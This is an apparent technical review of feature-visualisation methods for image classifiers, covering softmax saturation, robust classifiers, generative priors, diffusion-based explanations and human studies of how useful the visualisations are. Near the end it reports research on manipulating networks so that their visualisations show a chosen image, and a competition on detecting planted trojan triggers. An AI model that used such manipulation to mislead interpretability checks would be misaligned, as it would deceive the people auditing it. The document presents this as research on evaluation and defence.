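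In a separate study, 42 people did a version of the covered-photograph task. For class outputs, they chose correctly every time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 93 per cent of the time with MACO and 90 per cent with the Fourier method. For hidden units, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. The study had no control group to measure how often people could guess the answer without visualisations. In a pilot for the MACO study, participants who saw no visualisations were right 83 per cent of the time when the covered areas followed the task's original design.

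VITAL sorts the activations, which discards their positions, so its loss constrains the choice of features more than their arrangement. Its typical failures include confusing images of vacuum cleaners and ambulances, a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, and some ViT-L-32 images, such as those for "scorpion", that do not clearly show the class.

### Content the unit does not need

Matching all the activations reproduces whatever the reference photographs have in common, whether or not it is relevant. If most photographs of a bird include grass, the visualisation will too, and it may look convincing even though it is misleading, because it resembles the photographs.

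Görgün and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and relevance weighting is their main reply. It can also work for classes. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, while the unweighted image showed the whole mushroom. But they left relevance weighting out of their standard class images, because people recognise an object more easily when they see all of it. They call this a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model. The class scores in the table therefore come from the version with less protection against imported content.

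Relevance scores can also bring saturation back. Guided backpropagation, one way to compute them, modifies the ordinary gradient. If a researcher applied it to a class probability instead of a logit, the softmax factor would shrink the scores.

Görgün and colleagues also varied the references. Photographs from the test set worked nearly as well as training images, so the network need not have seen the references. They then mixed 20 images from other classes into the references. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of the resulting pictures to the intended class. They point out that the pictures remained much more stable than those of earlier methods. The figures also show that the references can change a picture greatly without changing the network's classification, which supports the objection for class images.

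The evidence for VITAL is stronger for hidden units. Across 90 units in ResNet50, its images activated a unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 top photographs in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 31 per cent for the Fourier method and 26 per cent for MACO, although both try to maximise the activation. VITAL's images therefore contain something that drives these units, even if they also contain other things. A stricter test would be to add a mark to every reference photograph, confirm that it doesn't affect the target's activation, and see whether the mark appears in the visualisation.

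### Changing the network instead

Another remedy leaves the objective and the image almost unconstrained and replaces the classifier. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L(x,y)$ for images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training minimises

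$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the most harmful change of length at most $\epsilon$. The network can no longer rely on features that such a small change could reverse, and many noise-like patterns are of this kind.

Santurkar and colleagues made images of a class by fitting a Gaussian distribution to small versions of photographs of that class and drawing a blurry starting image from the distribution. They then lowered the classification loss for 60 steps, keeping the result within a distance of 40 from the starting image, about 13 times the limit on changes during training. They used no smoothness penalty or generator, and the images were varied and recognisable. When they started from a photograph and maximised the score of another class, the object in the photograph took on visible features of that class.

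The loss is cross-entropy, so minimising it is gradient ascent on the log-probability, which saturates as the probability nears 1. Two things probably keep saturation from spoiling the image. These attacks usually take steps of a fixed length, which cancels the softmax factor. Adversarial training also discourages the log-odds from changing steeply. In the earlier simplified run, where the log-odds had a slope of 1, the probability rose from 0.001 to 0.9999 as the image moved a distance of 16. With a slope of 0.1, the image would have to move 161, so it would change much more before the output saturated.

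Image quality also depends on the direction of the gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that maximising a class probability produces meaningful features with a robust classifier, but imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary one. Both cases use the same objective, so the softmax formula alone cannot explain the poor images.

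The results were mixed by standard measures. The Inception Score rewards varied images that a classifier labels confidently. On ImageNet, the images scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. Their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score partly to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers more confident too.

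The starting images also supply some of the colour and layout, as the cluster averages did in earlier work. The method can still expose what a classifier has learned. In one experiment, a robust classifier trained to separate horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and turning an image of a zebra into one of a horse did not work as expected. A stronger constraint towards realistic horses might have hidden this association.

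The drawback is that the images show what a different network has learned. The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45 per cent accurate, and training had removed its reliance on the small, fragile patterns that an ordinary classifier may use. A researcher studying how an ordinary network makes its decisions therefore cannot assume that a robust version relies on the same features. *MAGIC* (2022) reduces the loss of accuracy with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes. Such a network may be closer to the ordinary one, but a researcher would still have to check whether the two share the features that appear in the images.

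## Can a learned image prior make probability a good objective?

A learned image prior is a generative model trained on many photographs. It can supply whole objects and scenes, whereas the regularisers described so far encode only simpler properties such as smoothness. With a good enough prior, the image might still come out well when the class gradient fades, because the prior could complete the picture once the classifier is confident. But anyone studying the classifier would then have to work out which parts of the picture came from the prior.

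### Sampling typical images of a class

Suppose we want typical images of a bee instead of the one image that a network scores highest. Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p_c(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the image $x$ among real images, and $p_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a program can follow the gradient of each part. In the notation of the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, one step of the sampler is

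$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p_c(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

- The class term, with step size $\epsilon_1$, makes the network more confident in the class.
- The realism term, with step size $\epsilon_2$, makes the image more like a real image of any kind.
- The noise term adds random numbers with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, so that the run moves among different images instead of settling on one.

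This is an approximate form of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard sampling method, without the test that accepts or rejects each move. In theory $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ should be equal, but Nguyen and colleagues found in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that setting them separately worked better. If $\epsilon_1$ is $\beta$ times $\epsilon_2$ and the noise matches $\epsilon_2$, the sampler's target distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,p_c(x)^\beta$, so a $\beta$ above 1 gives the classifier more influence.

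Several older methods are special cases. Gradient ascent without a regulariser has only the class term, and an L2 penalty adds a realism term based on a Gaussian prior. Neither method adds noise, so their results vary less.

In this framework, the class gradient is supposed to fade. If two images have class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999, the classifier gives the second only 1.01 times as much weight as the first. If the first is twice as common among real images, it should still appear nearly twice as often. With the logit in place of the log-probability, an image whose logit was 10 higher would receive about 22,000 times as much weight, even if both images had a probability close to 1.

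The argument depends on the quality of the prior. In the earlier linear example, an L2 penalty of strength 0.01 corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 for every pixel value. Ascent on the log-probability found the most probable image, a faint pattern of length 3.4. In samples from the same distribution, the pattern has an average length of 7.9, but every other direction contains noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this noise has a length of about 3,900 and hides the pattern. Even a correct sampler would produce useless pictures with this prior, because real photographs do not look like Gaussian noise.

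### Generator networks in 2016

In May 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced Deep Generator Network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), which searches the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. It works as follows:

1. Run photographs through CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, as far as its first fully connected layer. The layer describes each photograph by 4,096 numbers, called its code.
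2. Train a generator to turn each code back into the photograph. The training rewards matching pixels, matching activations inside the network, and images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.
3. Freeze the generator, choose a starting code $h$, and pass the generated image $G(h)$ to the network under study.
4. Backpropagate from the target unit through both networks to the code, then adjust the code.
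5. Shrink the code slightly, clip it to a normal range, and repeat from the generation of the image.

One change to the code alters many pixels together, which helps to produce a whole object instead of scattered parts. But the generator does not remove the softmax factor. If $J$ is the table of rates at which the pixels change with the code, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the code is

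$$(1-p_c)\,J^{\top} d$$

A run can therefore still stall near a probability of 1. Even if the code has hardly changed by then, a realistic starting code still produces a realistic image, whereas optimising pixels directly may leave only grey or noise.

DGN-AM's main weakness was a lack of variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all its images showed a close-up of one plant against a green background. They resembled the nine photographs that activated the class most, but random photographs of cardoons varied far more. Different starting codes often led to the same kind of image.

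Seven months later, Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this with the full three-term sampler. Its realism term uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. If $R(h)$ is the denoised version of a code and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise used in training, then for small noise

$$\nabla \log p(h) \approx \frac{R(h)-h}{\sigma^2}$$

The change made by the denoiser thus points towards more probable codes. The group compared several versions:

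| Version | Model of what is realistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for pixels | Poor model of images, slow movement between them |
| DGN-AM | Gaussian distribution of codes | Realistic images with little variety |
| PPGN-h | Seven-layer denoiser for codes | Faster than PPGN-x, but images much like those of DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Denoiser that draws an image from the code and encodes it again | Much faster movement and better images than DGN-AM or PPGN-h |

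PPGN-h already had a learned prior and added noise at every step, but these were not enough to produce variety. Nguyen and colleagues blamed its poor model of the codes. A Gaussian prior has a single peak and pulls every run towards it, while a good learned prior can have a separate peak for each kind of realistic image. The joint version models the codes better because it must generate a realistic image on the way from one code to the next. A variant of it made varied, often nearly photorealistic images of 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its images of cardoons looked more like the random photographs than like the top nine.

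This succeeded at sampling, but images that look more typical do not necessarily reveal more about a network. Suppose two networks give the same class probability to every realistic image but respond differently to noise-like patterns. With a perfect prior, the sampler would produce the same images for both, so the images would not show how the networks differ.

### Choosing the words of a prompt

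Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Stable Diffusion does this under the guidance of a text prompt. DiffExplainer, from a group that overlaps with the developers of DEXTER, adjusts a prompt made of lists of numbers that need not correspond to words. *DEXTER* restricts the prompt to real words, so that a person can read the result as well as look at it. For a class, one step goes as follows:

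1. Place an adjustable list of 768 numbers before a sentence with gaps, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. Let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose a word for each gap. A technique called Gumbel-softmax makes definite choices while still allowing a gradient to pass through.
3. Translate the words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and generate an image in four denoising steps.
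4. Run the classifier on the image and compute $-\log p_c$.
5. Backpropagate through the whole chain and adjust the 768 numbers.

Nothing else in the chain changes. When the class probability is close to 1, the classifier's gradient shrinks as usual, but Stable Diffusion still produces a complete image from the current prompt.

In DEXTER's preliminary runs, the gradients reaching the adjustable numbers were so small that the optimisation slowed down or failed. The long path back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT is a more plausible cause than softmax saturation near 1, because these runs were failing to find good prompts in the first place.

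The remedy was an additional loss that acts directly on BERT. The program records the average classifier loss for each word it has tried, and trains the adjustable numbers to make BERT choose the word with the lowest average. For 30 ImageNet classes, the developers generated 100 images per class from the final prompts and measured the share that the classifier assigned to the intended class. The additional loss raised the average share from 11.8 to 75.4 per cent with several words per prompt, and from 23.7 to 43.9 per cent with a single word.

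*DEXTER* also compares image quality across methods. CLIP-IQA measures whether CLIP finds an image closer to the words "Good photo." or "Bad photo.", and a semantic version adds the class name to both phrases. The maximum is 1:

| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regularisers (Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Natural-image penalties (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
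| DGN-AM | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The two diffusion methods score highest, as expected from models trained to produce photographs. But neither score involves the classifier under study, so a perfect photograph of the wrong features could also score well.

In a study, 100 online participants compared generated images with the parts of real photographs that activated particular hidden features. They more often judged DEXTER's images to match in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's to match in shape, texture or colour. This suggests a drawback of using real words, since a few words can name an object more easily than they can specify a texture.

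### Steering the diffusion process directly

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid prompts. They argue that an explanation of a unit should be a distribution of images, chosen to meet two conditions. Its images should activate the unit strongly on average, and the distribution should stay as close as possible to that of natural images. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p$ for the distribution of natural images and $q$ for the explanation. The divergence is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$ over images drawn from $q$, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $m$ the required average, the closest distribution with $\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] \ge m$ has the form

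$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a higher required average means a larger $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft constraint. A hard constraint would instead discard every image below some threshold. A small example shows the difference for a unit that detects heart shapes:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share of natural images | Share after hard threshold | Share under soft constraint |
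|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heart | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Vague heart | 2 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Clear heart | 4 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Both explanations have an average activation of 2.2. The KL divergence from natural images is 2.30 for the hard threshold and 1.51 for the soft constraint. The threshold mostly keeps images that barely pass it, while the soft constraint favours clear hearts. But the soft constraint applies only to the average activation, and 29 per cent of its images contain no heart.

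If $s(x)$ is the log-probability of a class and $\beta$ is 1, the formula becomes $p(x)\,p_c(x)$, the distribution that Bayes' rule gave earlier. The log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the classifier barely affects the choice between images that it already classifies with confidence. A hidden feature's influence, by contrast, keeps growing with its activation.

The sampler, EnergyDPS, adds the unit's gradient to an existing diffusion model without retraining it:

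1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy one.
3. Compute the activation $s(\hat{x}_0)$ and backpropagate to the noisy image.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which includes a little fresh noise.
5. Add the activation's gradient, multiplied by $\beta$ and a step size, and repeat from the estimate of the finished image.

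Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this process samples from the intended distribution. The ideal correction at each noise level depends on a ratio of densities that nobody can compute directly, so EnergyDPS substitutes the gradient at the estimated finished image. The proof does not quantify the resulting error.

The practical version also switches off the activation's gradient whenever the activation exceeds a cap that the researcher chooses. The diffusion model alone then changes the image, much as a prior would after a class probability had saturated, except that softmax imposes its limit automatically.

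### How EnergyDPS performed

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network trained without class labels. They used 100 features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two AI models then saw four images per feature without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4:

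| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP (automatic quality score) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (automatic quality score) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Average human rating | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages here come from the four people's separate scores and differ slightly from those in the paper's summary. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, which is better evidence than the averages because the raters used the scale very differently. One person gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also agreed most closely with one another. In a deeper layer, however, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost the same QualiCLIP score, about 0.43.

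Zhou and colleagues also tried DEXTER on a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached around 15. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts can describe most classes but cannot describe many hidden features, which may have no name. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the DEXTER study, in which participants saw fewer matches in shape and texture.

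The experiments show that the method can produce clearer images of hidden features. None of the experiments targeted a class probability, so they do not show that the method solves softmax saturation.

### What comes from the prior, and what from the network?

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that a powerful prior can mislead, because a visible feature may come from the prior, the network or both. Saturation makes this more likely. When the class probability is 0.9999, the prior can change any detail that hardly affects the probability. If a change lowers the probability to 0.9, the factor $1-p$ in the formula grows from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the class gradient becomes strong enough to oppose the change. The class probability might depend on the bee's stripes but not on the flower beneath it, yet both would look equally convincing in the finished picture.

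One reply is that the DGN-AM generator could produce unrealistic images, including blurred, cut-up and colour-swapped ones. In the colour test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet on photographs whose red, green and blue channels were in the wrong order. Images generated for this network had the same wrong colours, so the prior had not forced them back to natural ones. But the colour change affected every training image, so the network probably gave a strong signal for it. The test provides little evidence about details that the network ignores.

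Predictions that hold for real photographs are better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to find images for which a captioning network would produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds. Because the generator was trained on ImageNet, which includes many images of birds, their absence suggested that the captioning network did not need a bird to produce that caption. The researchers confirmed this by erasing the bird from a real photograph, for which the network still produced a caption that included a bird.

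In one of several tests of the same question, *DEXTER* started the optimisation from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier assigned 76.8 per cent of the final images to the intended class, compared with 75.4 per cent after an ordinary start. The method can evidently recover from a bad first word, but Stable Diffusion drew the images in both cases, so any bias in its drawings would have remained.

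A comparison of prompts says more about Stable Diffusion's contribution. The 30 test classes came from a dataset that marks the features a classifier uses as core, if they belong to the object, or spurious, if they belong to something that merely appears with it. The percentages are again images that the classifier assigned to the intended class:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
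|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Caption based on DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER prompt | 63.0% | 87.9% |

For classes with core features, the class name did almost as well as a prompt optimised for the classifier. Stable Diffusion can already generate a tiger without the classifier, so a convincing tiger is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. The optimised prompt did much better for classes with spurious features, so it probably contained information from the classifier, but the results varied widely between classes.

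DEXTER also kept the image model fixed and changed the classifier. It compared two classifiers trained to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. A language model wrote reports on the images generated for each. For the younger group, the report on the biased classifier mentioned an excess of men, while the report on the balanced classifier found no significant bias. Because the image model was the same, this difference points to the classifier, although counts of the men and women in the images would have been stronger evidence. For the older group, the report on the biased classifier said that the people looked mostly youthful. That is an odd feature for recognising people in their fifties, and it may have come from Stable Diffusion.

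Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how much a prior can affect the image even at high activation. They steered EnergyDPS with both a hidden feature and a text description of a great white shark. As they increased the text's influence, the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. In a similar test, the images came to resemble a chosen reference photograph, again at nearly the same activation. Zhou and colleagues present this as a warning against adding outside objectives, but it also applies to priors, because if very different images activate a feature equally, something other than the activation must determine which one is produced.

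They also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM hardly changed. The face model still scored higher on QualiCLIP than MACO or DiffExplainer, although most of the features presumably had nothing to do with faces. High image quality is therefore poor evidence that the details come from the network being visualised.

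Guidance from the feature that seems to detect hearts has a large effect on the images. Zhou and colleagues compared guided and unguided images using a metric related to FID, in which larger values mean a greater difference. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32. Guidance raised the difference to 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2, and to 64.7 at 16.2. The diffusion model therefore does not simply ignore the feature, but the metric compares whole sets of images and does not identify the source of individual details.

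A researcher could test this more directly by generating images for one unit with several broad priors, each trained on different photographs. Details that appeared with every prior would be more likely to come from the network, though the priors could share a bias. The researcher could then remove each detail from real photographs and measure the change in the unit's activation. For a class, the log-odds should be measured instead of the probability, which might hardly change if it is saturated. These tests would still miss anything that natural-image priors cannot produce. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method may leave out unnatural patterns that matter to the network. These could include the high-frequency patterns that earlier methods tried to suppress.

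## How can one tell whether a remedy has worked?

A remedy can make the optimisation succeed, make the image look natural, or make the image show people something true about the network. Succeeding at one does not guarantee the others. The AlexNet runs that reached a probability of 99.99 per cent with unrecognisable patterns succeeded only at optimisation. A tiger that Stable Diffusion draws from the word "tiger" looks natural but contains no information about the classifier. A faithful picture can also look wrong, because if a network recognises boats by the water around them, its picture of a boat should be mostly water.

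### Did the optimisation succeed?

The final probability is the weakest evidence of success. Very different logits can all give a probability of exactly 1 because of rounding. Even without rounding, a high probability only confirms that the program raised its objective, not whether the run stopped at a faint image or whether the target logit fell along the way.

The program should therefore also record the logit, the log-odds and the gradient's length. When two methods maximise different quantities, the researcher should measure both sets of finished images on the same quantities, since each method has an advantage on its own objective.

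A small gradient is ambiguous, because it can mean a peak, a plateau or a saturated output. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used the gradient's length to decide when to stop optimising. They were visualising hidden units in seven convolutional networks, and the usual fixed number of steps did not suit all of them. Their program ran at least 2,500 steps and smoothed the gradient lengths with a sliding window. It stopped once the average length in the latest window was larger than in the one before, which indicates that the gradient has stopped shrinking.

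This rule would fail on class probabilities. In the earlier simplified run, plain ascent on the raw probability starts at 0.001, and the gradient grows for about the first 10,100 steps, so the rule would stop the run at the minimum of 2,500 steps, when the probability is only about 0.0013. With the log-probability, the gradient shrinks throughout, so in exact arithmetic the rule would never stop the run. A rule based on the log-odds would avoid both problems.

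The activations that synthetic images produce can be compared with those from photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded the highest activation a unit reached on any photograph in the dataset, and checked that the synthetic images exceeded it. They then searched for the largest weight on the diversity term that still met this condition, first raising the weight tenfold at a time and then narrowing the range in six steps. This made the images from different networks comparable in how well they activated their units. For a class output, the highest log-odds among photographs could serve the same purpose.

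In a 2026 study with TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses, the predicted response of a face area was about four times as strong for an optimised stimulus as for a photograph. This is good evidence that the ascent worked on the model. Because the response is a prediction, the figure alone does not show that a real brain would respond four times as strongly. It also does not show what a viewer could learn from the stimulus.

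Many researchers still judge by eye when to stop the ascent. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) chose whichever number of steps, from 6 to 512, looked best for each of six pictures of output units, and remarked that there is no principled way to choose it. Choosing by eye makes a picture more attractive, but it conflates whether the ascent succeeded with whether its result looks good.

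### Does the image look natural?

FID compares two sets of images. A program runs both sets through an Inception network and records 2,048 numbers for each image from a late layer. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

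If each image is described by a single number, FID is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator that always makes the same picture, with a value of 5, has a standard deviation of 0 and therefore an FID of 4. FID thus penalises a lack of variety as well as unrealistic content.

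When all classes are pooled, FID does not measure whether each image matches its class. If a method drew perfect flies for "bee" and perfect bees for "fly", swapping the two sets of images would not change the score. FID also depends on sample size, because a small set gives a poor estimate of the mean and covariance and usually makes the score worse. Scores from studies with different numbers of images are therefore hard to compare.

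Perceptual distance compares two individual pictures. LPIPS, the usual version, runs both through a network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their activations at each position. A lower value means the pictures are more similar. The measure needs a reference picture, which a feature visualisation seldom has, because a class has no single correct image.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, did have a reference, because they altered networks so that the ascent would end near an image of their choice. In one experiment they tried to make the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50 produce a Dalmatian. They controlled how much weight the alteration gave to preserving the network's original behaviour, and measured the distance from the resulting visualisations to the Dalmatian photograph in several ways:

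| Network | Accuracy on test images | Mean squared pixel error (lower is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | CLIP similarity (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13% | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Altered, behaviour mostly preserved | 75.13% | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Altered, behaviour destroyed | 0.21% | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The ruined network produced the best match of the three by pixel error. But the network that had kept most of its accuracy was best by LPIPS and CLIP, and its pictures did contain Dalmatian fur and eyes.

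Pixel error is biased towards averaged pictures. If the reference has pixel values with variance $v$ around their mean, an unrelated picture with the same mean and variance has an expected squared error of $2v$, while a flat picture of the mean colour has an error of only $v$. A featureless grey image therefore has a lower expected error than a sharp one with details in the wrong places. This makes pixel error particularly unsuitable for testing a remedy for faint or averaged images.

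Checking whether a second network recognises the picture is closer to what a viewer does, but the second network may respond to the same meaningless textures as the first, particularly if both learned from the same photographs. The check also penalises pictures that accurately show a network's mistake. If the boat classifier's picture is mostly water, a second network may label it "lake", and the picture would then count as a failure even though it correctly shows the researcher that the classifier responds to water.

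The CLIP-IQA score itself saturates near 1, so large differences in similarity can look negligible there. CLIP-IQA multiplies the image's similarities to "Good photo." and "Bad photo." by about 100 and applies a softmax. Similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 give a score of 0.953, while 0.29 and 0.24 give 0.993.

A learned prior can improve all four measures without making a picture more faithful:

| Measure | What it compares | What a prior can do |
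|---|---|---|
| FID | Statistics of two sets of images | Supply realistic, varied images whatever the network has learned |
| LPIPS | Activations for two pictures, position by position | Reproduce the reference photograph |
| Second network's accuracy | Its label and the intended class | Draw a typical member of the class from its own training |
| CLIP-IQA | Similarity to two phrases about quality | Add sharp focus, natural light and clean backgrounds |

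CLIP is also not a fully independent way to evaluate images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, because those versions encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A more demanding test is whether a visualisation helps someone predict how the network will respond to new images. Borowski and colleagues asked people to pick which of two new photographs produced the stronger activation. People chose more accurately when their reference images were photographs than when they were synthetic images.

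The photographs may have had an advantage because they resembled the correct answers overall. Both came from the same dataset and were among the images that activated the channel most strongly. A participant could match one beach with another without knowing whether the channel responded to sand, sea or sky. Synthetic images are supposed to do better in such cases, where several features occur together.

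In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that removes this advantage:

1. Choose a channel in InceptionV1 and a photograph that activates it strongly.
2. Cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. Try every position, and keep the copy with the highest activation and the copy with the lowest.
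3. Show a participant both copies, along with nine reference images for the channel.
4. Ask which copy activates the channel more.

Both copies show the same scene, so the participant has to work out which part of it matters. Five groups of 50 online participants, all of whom had passed checks on attention and understanding, each answered 18 main questions. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts:

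| Reference images | Online participants correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The margins of error for the online participants, two standard errors either way, were 3 or 4 percentage points. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs.

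Simple rules that ignored the channel did almost as well. One rule chose the copy in which the square hid the least varied region, and another chose the copy that left more of the main object visible. Both were correct 63 per cent of the time. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed with one another less than those who saw no references. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, the synthetic group scored 0.14, the group without references 0.28 and the photograph group 0.33. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people interpret photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar.

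Synthetic images and photographs may not be equally informative, even though their scores were equal. Each group gave 900 main answers. Even if the answers were independent, a study of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The square is also imprecise, since it may hide several features at once or only part of the important one. Performance varied greatly between channels and tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

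In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reused the task of choosing between two photographs to test nine networks. They drew about 84 hidden units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two photographs they thought would activate it more. The images they saw first were either all synthetic or all natural. The main results cover 76,000 answers that passed the quality checks.

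Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs, and they did no better on the newest networks than on InceptionV1. They did worse with synthetic images in all seven networks tested with both kinds of reference. Zimmermann and colleagues have no synthetic results for the two vision transformers because they found no method for them that they considered sound. One existing method added large-scale noise at each step, which they thought amounted to a random search for activating images.

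Participants did significantly better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, although photographs that strongly activated the adversarially trained network were still far more useful. This supports changing the network to make visualisations more informative, though the resulting images describe the changed network rather than the original.

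The first version of the test used photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range, while a harder version used slightly less extreme ones. In the harder version, performance with synthetic images fell close to chance for the two networks retested, and performance with photographs also dropped sharply. People could often recognise what activated a unit most, but had much more trouble predicting its response to less extreme images.

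For synthetic images, performance also declined as the networks' classification accuracy rose. This fits the earlier finding that standard visualisation methods work less well on newer architectures. However, Zimmermann and colleagues adapted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term to each unit, so the decline may be due more to the method than to the networks.

In human studies of MACO and VITAL, people did well with both methods on class outputs, which is more encouraging than the results for hidden units. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and image methods.

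### Finding a planted trigger

Most experiments of this kind have no independent record of what a unit has learned, but a planted trigger provides one. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* used an image classifier with planted triggers, called trojans, and asked entrants to produce images that would help online workers identify them. An image could look strange and still succeed, so natural appearance mattered less than in most user studies.

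The organisers featured four entries, including the one by Tagade and Rumbelow. The entries set a new record on an existing benchmark, but helping people identify trojans reliably remained difficult. The test is a good measure of practical use because its answers are known in advance. However, a trigger is an unusual feature, deliberately made strong enough to change the classification, so a method that finds one may still miss weaker features that arise in ordinary training. The entries also differed in many ways besides their objectives, so their results do not isolate the effect of the objective.

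### Do visualisations activate the network as photographs do?

Geirhos and colleagues tested faithfulness without human participants. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate many of the same units. A good visualisation of the class "cat" should activate those units too. If it gets a high cat score through different units, it may reveal little about how the network recognises real cats.

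They visualised output units of InceptionV1, before the softmax, and compared activations layer by layer using Spearman's rank correlation. This measures whether two images put the units in a similar order from least to most active. They then rescaled the result:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{visualisation}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}$$

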